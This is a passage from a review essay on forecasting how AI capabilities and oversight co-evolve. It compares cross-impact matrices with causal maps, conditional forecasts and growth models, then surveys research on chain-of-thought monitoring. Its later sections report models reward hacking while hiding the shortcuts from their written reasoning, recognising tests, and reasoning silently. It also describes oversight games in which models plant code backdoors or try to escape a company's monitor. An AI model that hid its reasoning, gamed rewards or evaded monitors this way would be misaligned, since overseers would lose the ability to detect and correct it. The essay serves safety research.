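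Haapasalo (2025) compared the two readings over 100 optimisation runs. They gave similar results for the most probable scenarios, which made up 10 percent of the total probability, but significantly different results for the rest. Haapasalo found "no practical advantage" in the odds reading and considered both viable. Agreement on the most probable scenarios may be enough for a planner looking for the leading ones. It is less reassuring for a risk assessment, because the less probable scenarios are the reason for using probabilities, and the results for them depend on which reading the analyst chooses.

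### What to do with inconsistent answers

Salo and colleagues try to prevent contradictions. Before each new question, their program calculates which answers are compatible with the earlier ones. In the worked example, the expert would have to choose a multiplier between 0 and 2. This keeps the model coherent, but it gives the earliest answers great influence, even though the expert may be surer of the later ones.

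Roponen and Salo let experts contradict themselves, then find the probabilities that best fit their answers. The expert's numbers imply that a and b occur together with a probability of 3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. The program keeps the probability of each individual outcome exactly as stated and minimises the squared differences between such targets and the fitted probabilities. With only this multiplier to fit, the closest possible value to 0.45 is 0.3, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to 2.

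The fitted model would thus imply that oversight cannot keep pace without quick progress in interpretability, a claim the expert never made. Enzer's 1970s method for repairing inconsistent answers would have had the same effect, since it moved impossible probabilities to the nearest possible value. Roponen and Salo's procedure can at least identify the answers that differ most from the fitted ones, so the experts can reconsider them.

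They tested the method in a study of how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. Experts on military logistics and 3D printing discussed the factors in a four-hour online workshop and settled on eleven. Each factor had three possible outcomes, which gives 177,147 scenarios. The experts scored influences from -3 to +3, and the analysts converted the scores into multipliers from 1/3 to 3.

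The answers contained many contradictions. In a part of the matrix that Haapasalo reproduces, stable growth of the industry doubles the probability of one level of printing costs from 40 to 80 percent but leaves the other two levels at 50 and 10 percent, so the three add up to 140 percent. An expert who thinks about each cell separately can easily produce a row like this.

Fitting all the scenarios at once would have needed too much memory, so Roponen and Salo add one factor at a time and consider only the earlier factors that matter for it. The experts leave out pairs in which one factor gives no further information about the other. With these shortcuts, a laptop calculated the probabilities in 3.9 seconds.

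The study estimated a 41 percent chance that 3D printing would not play a major role in supplying spare parts in peacetime or in a crisis. The analysts could also fix some outcomes and see how the others changed. Given the most likely developments outside the military, printed parts would probably be important in a crisis but not in peacetime. Roponen and Salo concluded that the military should prepare for crisis use deliberately, because peacetime needs alone would probably not bring it about. An AI company could similarly fix "AI does most AI research" and see how far the chance of adequate oversight falls.

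Probabilities for detailed scenarios deserve less trust than the software's output might suggest. Eleven factors with three outcomes each allow at most 495 multipliers, far too few to determine 177,147 probabilities. Many sets of probabilities may fit the experts' answers equally well, and Roponen and Salo's software chooses one that is close to uniform where the experts have given no information. They also show how to find other solutions, such as the one that gives a particular scenario its highest possible probability. A company worried about a specific disaster would probably want that maximum more than the default figure.

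### AXIOM

Panula-Ontto's method AXIOM avoids contradictions by requiring less information from experts. They give each outcome an initial probability and choose impacts from a menu, such as "+1" or "+3". Each impact is a function that updates an outcome's probability. The standard functions are equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.7 for "+1" and 4.8 for "+3". A simulation fixes the outcome of one factor at a time, applying the impacts after each, and is run many times. The results are the shares of runs in which each outcome or combination of outcomes occurs.

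Experts can fill in such a model without checking their answers against the laws of probability, but the simulation's results may then differ from the probabilities they entered. Suppose an expert gives oversight a 30 percent chance of keeping pace, and the simulation first determines whether interpretability progresses quickly or slowly, with each outcome occurring in half of the runs. Quick progress triples the odds that oversight keeps pace, which raises its chance to 56 percent, while slow progress leaves it at 30 percent. The overall chance is then 43 percent instead of the expert's 30 percent.

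Panula-Ontto considers such gaps mainly a sign that the initial estimates were inconsistent, and an expert could close this one by adding a negative impact for slow progress. A second drawback is harder to avoid. Someone who chooses "+3" cannot know what probability will result, because other impacts may already have changed the starting point. Panula-Ontto accepts this loss of precision because the method needs fewer answers.

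### The reply from supporters of CIB

Supporters of CIB can answer that nobody meant consistency to measure likelihood. Panula-Ontto quotes the method's stated aim as finding "plausible configurations" of influences. Salo and colleagues themselves note that the two sides use "consistent" differently. In their own method, the experts' statements are consistent if at least one set of probabilities satisfies all of them.

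This reply answers part of the criticism, because finding only 3 consistent scenarios out of 324 is not a failure if the aim was to find stable combinations. But the result doesn't help someone who wants to know how large a risk is, such as the company making the release decision.

A second reply is that invented probabilities can mislead. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the first scenario planners at the oil company Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN insisted that scenarios should never carry probabilities. Millett thinks probabilities are appropriate in only some cases, and stresses that they openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement. Readers can easily forget this when they see a figure like 41 percent.

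Roponen and Salo respond to seven objections that James Derbyshire published in 2017. They believe their method partly answers three. One of these is that analysts must know all possible outcomes before they can assign probabilities, and the method allows analysts to add factors or split outcomes later. They admit that computation cannot readily resolve the other four, which include the subjectivity of the estimates and the effect of crucial decisions, but they hope careful questioning of experts can deal with them. Subjectivity and crucial decisions both seem especially serious problems for alignment, where a single company's decision to hand its research over to AI could change most of the other probabilities in the matrix.

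Salo and colleagues reasonably counter that researchers can test probabilistic judgements by going back to earlier studies and comparing the stated multipliers with what happened. They could then correct experts who habitually overstate influences. Researchers can't check a CIB score of +2 this way because it isn't a testable prediction. For alignment, this advantage is still mostly theoretical, because few of the relevant developments have concluded.

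A company that uses CIB cannot estimate whether the risk is below its limit, and it must find another way to deal with the scenarios that CIB discards. To use probabilities instead, it needs a harm estimate for every scenario and many more numbers than its experts can give with confidence. If the experts state their uncertainty honestly, the resulting range of risk estimates may well include the limit. The company would then know that it had not shown the model to be safe, which it could not learn from a short list of consistent scenarios.

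## The case for causal maps, conditional forecasts and quantitative models instead

Apart from a few studies that list and filter combinations of factors, people who forecast AI progress have mostly used tools other than a matrix. They map which advances depend on which, estimate how likely one event is if another happens, or write equations for how AI speeds up AI research. They have rarely argued directly against cross-impact methods, so the case for these other tools rests mainly on how they work.

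The biggest advantage of these alternatives over cross-impact methods is that their errors are easier to find. Anyone can score a conditional forecast once the outcome is known, and a modeller can replace one faulty part of a causal model and see how much the result changes. Supporters of cross-impact methods can reply that most of the alternatives either handle feedback loops poorly or leave out alignment techniques.

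### Causal maps of capability milestones

A causal map shows developments as boxes and the influences between them as arrows. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024; first appeared in 2021) uses such maps to look for early warning signs of major AI progress. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. It can also mean something stronger, such as that B is impossible without A.

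Their method begins with interviews or surveys of experts about their own fields. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. A group of experts then draws arrows between the milestones, voting if they cannot agree, and looks for "canaries", which are milestones that unlock many others or form a bottleneck. Unlike a full cross-impact matrix, this method does not require people to judge every pair of milestones.

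Cremer and Whittlestone tried this out on AI that performs as well as an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. The milestones came from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. But the two researchers drew the arrows themselves, and they describe the map as far from definitive. Three milestones came out as central:

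- Abstract representations that keep different features of the world separate. On the map, grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depend on these.
- Flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. This would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations.
- The ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Reasoning about causes depends on this.

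A map like this can express a prerequisite more directly than a CIB matrix can. CIB adds up influences, so two scores of +2 outweigh a -3 from a missing prerequisite. If an arrow on a causal map means "impossible without", other positive influences can't make up for a missing prerequisite.

Researchers can also test the arrows one at a time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. If the map is right, models that can do this should contain the separated representations that mathematical reasoning supposedly depends on. Interpretability researchers could look for them, and if they found none, they could delete that arrow and keep the rest of the map. Cremer and Whittlestone themselves say that researchers can only learn how accurate the method is by trying it and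 tracking its predictions.

However, the map contains no timescales. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that one canary could lead to very rapid progress on the milestones that follow, leaving little time to act on the warning.

### Maps of arguments about AI risk

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped arguments instead of milestones. It extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. Each box contains a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and an arrow means that information about one changes the probability of another, whether or not there is a causal link. Users can enter their own probabilities, and the software can calculate what follows from them. Two people who disagree about the overall risk could use this to find which hypotheses account for their disagreement.

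This map does include alignment techniques. One of them is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for scalable oversight. A person solves hard problems with the help of several copies of a model, developers train a new model to imitate the results, and the process repeats. On the map, this research agenda succeeds only if all of the following are true:

- The research is ready before AI reaches roughly human level.
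- The method can compete with other ways of building AI on cost and ability.
- Every model that does as well as possible on the training objective has the intentions its developers want.

Faster progress in capabilities makes the first condition harder to meet because it brings the deadline forward. But the map also includes the possibility of a widely recognised warning that human-level AI is close, which could speed up safety research. The same advance can therefore both hurt and help an alignment technique, and the map shows these effects separately, whereas a single cross-impact score would have to combine them.

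The project's researchers had given each technique a largely separate path to success. They admitted that this structure suited interpretability less well, because interpretability can also support other techniques such as scalable oversight.

Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI scenarios, counts 26 main parameters in the map, each with sub-parameters. It calls the approach "relatively fragile" because so much work has to be right from the start, and doubts that a simple diagram can capture such complex and unprecedented developments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for newer work that uses fault trees, an engineering tool that links failures through "and" and "or" conditions. People disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, and entering different probabilities does not help someone who thinks an arrow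 should not be there.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. To express a dependency, forecasters estimate the event's probability both with and without the condition.

In 2023, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, ran a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with about 20 forecasters and AI experts. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked the experts which developments would lead to each, and turned the most important developments into forecasting questions. Five or six people answered a typical question, and the organisers reported the median forecast.

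One question was whether AI agents built from language models would improve themselves by rewriting the software around those models. The participants gave this a 90 percent chance without a policy that stops models from calling themselves through their developers' programming interfaces, and 67 percent with one. They thought such a policy had a 7 percent chance of being in place by 2027. These numbers imply an overall probability of

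0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88

Any three probabilities would have been consistent here. Forecasters who give both conditional probabilities cannot contradict themselves about a single pair of events, as experts who give multipliers can, but they can contradict themselves when they answer many overlapping questions. An analyst who needs a multiplier can calculate it afterwards, in this case as 0.67/0.88, or about 0.76.

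Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis reports that Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI averaged 0.207, which is only slightly better. This is a poor record, but users at least know about it, whereas they have no comparable figure for cross-impact analysis.

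Scoring works less well for dependencies than for single events. If no government introduces the policy, the 67 percent forecast can't be scored, and nobody can check whether the 23-point gap was right. The gap may also reflect something other than the policy's effect. For example, governments might act only after AI agents had already become dangerous, and self-improvement might be more likely in those futures regardless of the policy.

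Each question also needs a condition that people can check. The workshop put the chance of US limits on computing power for training by 2025 at 10 percent, rising to 30 percent if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. The organisers defined this as a disaster that leads a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. "Oversight keeps pace" would need an equally concrete definition before anyone could score a forecast about it.

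### Models of AI research automation

Quantitative models describe the feedback between AI and AI research with equations. Li and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to A. Progress then keeps accelerating if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1.

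In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. They stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate or long training runs could slow this acceleration.

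A cross-impact matrix has no equivalent of r. An expert could score the contribution of AI labour as +2 and the growing difficulty of research as -2, but no one could tell from those scores whether progress would speed up or fade, or how soon.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) goes into much more detail. It simulates how AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally improves itself without human researchers. With its median settings, the new version moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters broke this change of about five years down by cause:

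| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---:|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it automates coding fully | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Limits on computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from fixing a bug, and part from allowing for diminishing returns to research. Nobody could have traced an error in an intuitive forecast this precisely. It is also a little worrying that improving the model changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. Users of the earlier version could not have told from its output how much the forecast depended on how the model treated partial automation.

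The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved the dates in the other direction, with one forecaster's median for full automation of coding shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) accounted for the time needed to retrain models after each software improvement, which made a very fast takeoff less likely. It also found that progress had been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted.

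Other modellers dispute how these models are structured. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models that express research ability as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. It also notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how automated AI research is. Quantitative models still need expert judgement, since the AI Futures Project describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses.

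### Feedback and alignment in the same model

Whether supporters of cross-impact methods are right about what is missing depends on the tool. Two of the quantitative models include some form of alignment. Li and colleagues add an equation for oversight to their model of AI research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as something that people have to maintain and that decays exponentially if they abandon oversight while a gap remains in what they can measure.

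| Tool | Feedback loops | Alignment techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Whittlestone's causal map | Arrows could form a loop, but the map does not calculate what follows | None |
| MTAIR | None, because arrows never lead back to an earlier box | Several, with conditions for success |
| AI Pathways | Only through separate questions about different dates | None; the conditions are mainly policies and incidents |
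| AI Futures Model | Central to the model | None |
| Li and colleagues' oversight model | AI speeds up AI research, but better oversight does not affect it | One quantity for alignment, control and monitoring |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | The core model takes the scale of automation as given | One quantity for alignment |

Leaving out alignment may also make capability forecasts less accurate. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thinks poor alignment and poor judgement could become the main obstacle to automating coding. Existing data reflect some of this effect, but the obstacle would grow if technical skill improved faster than alignment and companies needed both.

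Li and colleagues come closest to what a model of alignment and capabilities would need. A fixed share θ of the AI workforce works on oversight, whose level is S, and the rest works on capabilities:

dS/dt = c · S^(1−β_S) · (θkA)^(λ_S)

kA is the size of the AI workforce, c is a constant, and λ_S and β_S have the same meanings for oversight research as λ and β for capabilities research. Better AI therefore speeds up oversight research too. As capabilities approach the point where the model diverges, the ratio of oversight to capabilities depends on whether λ_S − β_S is larger or smaller than λ − β.

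With the values that Li and colleagues use for capabilities, λ − β is 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39. Suppose labour helps oversight research equally, but ideas get harder to find somewhat faster, so that β_S is 1.20. The difference for oversight is then 0.20, so oversight improves without limit but falls further and further behind capabilities. Raising θ from 10 to 50 percent would not change that in the long run. If β_S were 0.90 instead, the difference would be 0.50 and oversight would pull ahead.

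Li and colleagues emphasise that spending a larger share on safety can still improve oversight and buy time before the limit, but that a high ratio of S to A does not prove that oversight is adequate. They recommend measuring how oversight research responds to labour, and how quickly it gets harder, as well as its budget.

S does not appear in the equation for A, so a company in the model cannot respond to poor oversight by automating less. A modeller could add that response but would have to choose an equation and estimate the size of the effect. A CIB matrix would need only rough scores, which is an advantage when nobody has measured the effect. It can also treat interpretability, reasoning monitoring and scalable oversight as separate descriptors. Li and colleagues use a single quantity, which cannot show one of these improving while another gets worse.

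## How interpretability and the monitoring of written reasoning depend on capabilities

The value of a matrix with separate descriptors for interpretability and reasoning monitoring depends on how well experts justify its scores. An expert who enters a score of -2 should be able to say which change in AI has the effect, which technique it affects and under what conditions. Colleagues also need to know whether the score rests on a controlled experiment, a trend across a few models or only an argument.

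### Capable models and interpretability

More capable AI helps interpretability mainly by automating some of the research. A large model has far more internal components than people could label by hand. An AI system can read the passages that activate a component most strongly and suggest what the component responds to, and researchers can check whether that label predicts the component's activity on new text. AI agents can also audit other models for hidden flaws, and researchers can test these agents on models with deliberately planted flaws.

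The score for the effect of capable research agents on interpretability should therefore be positive, provided that people can check the agents' results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* raised the difficulty of doing so. Without a measurement of how much agents speed up the field, an expert can defend the sign of this score much better than its size.

Even fast progress in interpretability may not produce tools that developers can depend on. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called the progress promising but thought that reliable tools for overseeing AI agents would take further research breakthroughs.

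Interpretability could also speed up capabilities, since a researcher who understands how a network computes something may see how to improve the network. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* warned of such side effects, but the warning does not show how large this effect is. An analyst could leave this cell at zero, then try +1 and see whether the scenarios change.

### Recognising tests

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it does in ordinary use, which makes the test less informative. Interpretability researchers use probes to look for this recognition. To build a simple probe, they average a model's internal activity over prompts that resemble tests and over prompts that resemble ordinary use, then take the difference between the two averages. They then score how well this difference separates new prompts of the two kinds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

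It is unclear whether larger models are more likely to recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal of this recognition grows smoothly with model size, with only minor differences among four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, disputes this after testing 11 models from three families on 400 examples. Among six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 in the 3-billion-parameter model, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and ended at 0.730 in the largest. In Google's Gemma 2, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. Manek argues that earlier work typically covered only one or two sizes per family, which would have hidden such rises and falls.

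The largest model in Manek's study has 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. But they suggest one way that size makes interpretability harder. In Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the probe worked best in the final layers, about 96 percent of the way through the network. In the two largest models, it worked best in the first few layers, about 2 or 3 percent of the way through. Researchers who reused a probe at the same relative depth in a larger model might therefore miss the signal. The two Llama 3.2 models showed no such shift, but they are close in size.

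A model may also contain information that does not show in its answers. The smaller Llama model gave the clearest internal signal, at 0.873, yet when Manek asked it directly to tell tests from ordinary use, it did no better than chance. This comparison is weak because only 60 percent of the model's answers were usable. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

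Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also help developers notice when the model recognises a test, as Korbak and colleagues point out. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers may lose some of their ability to judge whether their tests are valid.

### Why written reasoning can be useful

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect written reasoning to reveal misbehaviour. The more important one comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each word through a series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it out as text and reads it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which works as a kind of memory. People can usually understand this text because models learn from human language.

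The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they do not have to. Some have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. This habit is useful, but developers cannot rely on it, because a model that does not need to write out its reasoning could stop.

Korbak and colleagues accept that even a model that needs to write out its reasoning might write down only the harmless part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates failures of this general kind in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. Its experiments intervened on the models' reasoning to establish that they needed the text to reach their answers, yet monitoring still failed in some cases. An expert should therefore assume that the need to write helps monitoring but doesn't guarantee that it works.

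Korbak and colleagues also list several developments that could make written reasoning less useful:

- Much more reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for good results, could let their reasoning drift away from readable language.
- Developers could train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive.
- Training aimed only at final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parts of the model produce both.
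- New designs could let models reason at length without writing anything.

Only some of these are capability advances. Whether to train on written reasoning is largely a decision for developers, and it would need its own descriptor.

### Reasoning without writing

In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

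The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in those tests Astra solved, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. It puts the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way at about 6 minutes.

This supports a negative score for the effect of better silent reasoning on reasoning monitoring. The effect should be largest for tasks that a model once needed written steps to do and can now do silently. Tasks well beyond its silent ability still require written reasoning. But a dangerous task does not become harder just because models improve, so fewer dangerous tasks are likely to require written reasoning over time.

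Models seem to get better at silent reasoning as part of ordinary progress. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing if their initial training made them better at predicting text. Some design changes also improved reasoning without writing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also collects evidence of a strong correlation between how well models predict text and how well they reason silently. Developers try to improve prediction in initial training, so they could hardly avoid this effect without giving up some capability.

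Pachocki and colleagues found that later training, whether reinforcement learning or training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They consider this control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect the two together to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

The evidence on control is more mixed than the evidence on silent reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and found that leading models had little ability to control it. According to 凤凰网科技, the AI Security Institute later found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often this happens in actual use. Cheng (2026),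 in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more control than any model current in October 2026. Control may therefore depend as much on how a company trains its models as on how capable they are.

### The disputed effect of new designs

A looped model passes each word through the same layers several times, so it can compute more before it writes anything. Astra reportedly uses this design. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests how looping affects monitoring by varying the number of passes in two small models. In some tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and another AI system checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on the guess.

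The clearest effects appeared when the researchers told the models not to reveal what had decided their answers. As the number of loops rose from four to eight, the monitorability score of the smaller model changed as follows:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, scores based on the written reasoning stayed fairly stable. Worse task performance does not seem to explain the declines, because accuracy mostly held up and its changes did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability.

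Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor. Differences in training could have hidden an effect, so the experiment that varied only the loops is better causal evidence. But it covered one family of small models and does not show that Astra is harder to monitor because of its design.

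*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tests models that reason in internal states instead of words. Whether they were harder to monitor than models that reason in words depended on the task and the monitor. Training the monitors on hidden steps translated into words closed the gap for mathematics but not for question answering. Tools that read a model's internal states might therefore make up for some of what monitoring loses, which would justify a small positive score for the effect of interpretability on monitoring.

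### How often models report what influenced them

Researchers often test whether written reasoning is "faithful" by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models from nine families, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of influenced answers for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Young cites earlier tests that found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

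Model family and training method predicted these rates better than size did. This gives little support to an expert who would assign a strong negative score because they expect larger models to be less faithful. Acknowledgment also varied by type of hint, with rates of only 35.5 percent for "consistency" hints and 53.9 percent for hints that encouraged agreement with the user.

The percentages also depend on how researchers classify answers. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between studies are therefore weak evidence of real differences.

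*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to a good argument for the suggested answer, which the model then reports accurately. Low acknowledgement rates would then be weaker evidence of dishonesty. But a monitor that relied on the written reasoning to find out what influenced the model would still miss the hint.

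### When training penalises written reasoning

In October 2026, Google's safety reporting on Gemini 4 Argon described one of the clearest cases of training that damaged the monitoring of written reasoning. The reporting included an article by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run had applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) directly to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning.

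With the penalty, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But in the passage that Cheng quotes, Google also reports that features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 888 of them, leaving 112 unmentioned. If the total grew by the same 26 percent as the signs in the solutions, there would be 1,260 at the end, with about 801 mentioned and 459 unmentioned. A monitor that relied on open mentions would find about 10 percent fewer shortcuts, even though the model took more of them and left about four times as many unmentioned.

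The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

An expert could reasonably enter a strong negative score for the effect of such penalties on monitoring. The evidence comes from one small run, but it includes a comparison, which makes it stronger than a correlation. It also matches the danger that Korbak and colleagues described a year earlier.

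Models can learn to hide shortcuts even if nobody penalises them for mentioning them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models were trained with a common term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. With this term, models learned to take shortcuts while writing in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem.

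Training can also make monitoring easier. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that trains models to write reasoning that helps monitors predict their behaviour. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, including some that had been under direct pressure from a monitor. It also improved monitorability in undamaged models on three benchmarks, both for monitors that read the reasoning and for probes of internal activity. A single state called "developers train the written reasoning" would therefore be too broad, because such training can help or hinder monitoring depending on what it rewards.

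### Entries that the evidence supports

In the table below, "disputed" means that studies disagree about the sign, and "conditional" means that the effect depends on a third factor.

| If this happens | Effect on | Sign | Third factor or limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents can do interpretability research | Pace of interpretability | Positive, conditional | People must be able to check the results | Plausible mechanism, size unknown |
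| Models get larger | Usefulness of existing probes | Negative, conditional | The shift did not appear in every model family | One study of 11 fairly small models |
| Models get larger | Recognition of tests | Disputed | Model family and the sizes tested | Two studies with opposing results |
| Models reason better without writing | Reasoning monitoring | Negative, conditional | Very hard tasks still require writing | Tests by a government institute and OpenAI |
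| Models gain control over their written reasoning | Reasoning monitoring | Negative, conditional | Models must have a reason or an instruction to hide something | Several tests, with large differences between companies |
| New designs allow more hidden computation | Reasoning monitoring | Disputed | Task and type of monitor | Experiments with small models |
| Developers penalise shortcuts in written reasoning | Reasoning monitoring | Strongly negative | None established | One small training run with a comparison run |
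| Developers train models to write informative reasoning | Reasoning monitoring | Positive | Untested against much stronger silent reasoning | One study of damaged and undamaged models |

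## How scalable oversight and automated alignment research depend on capabilities

More capable models mostly make written reasoning harder to monitor. Their effect on scalable oversight is less clear, because the overseer is usually an AI system too. As models improve, the overseen system may get better at hiding things and the overseer may get better at finding them, so an expert filling in the matrix has to judge which improves more.

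### Oversight games between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games. A model in the role of "Houdini" tries to get past oversight, and a "Guard", typically a less capable model, tries to stop it. There were four games:

- In Mafia, one player (Houdini) secretly eliminates the others. The five villagers (Guards) discuss whom they suspect and vote players out.
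- In Debate, two models (Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge (the Guard), who cannot see the source text, picks a winner.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its original tests. The Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

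The researchers let many models play both roles and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They expected general ability to make no difference below some minimum, then to improve a model's play steadily, and finally to stop helping, as it does for tic-tac-toe players who no longer make mistakes. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The four oversight games differed in who benefits from extra ability:

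| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Rises, faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means people would prefer the stronger model's answer in about 10 of 11 comparisons. Success generally declined further as the gap grew. Debate's higher success rate, 51.7 percent, is barely better than the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

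These results do not support a single score for "models get more capable". Suppose the Guard's general rating is g and Houdini's is Δ points higher. Where general ability improves play steadily, the Guard's lead in the game is

E_G − E_H = (a_G − a_H) + (m_G − m_H) · g − m_H · Δ

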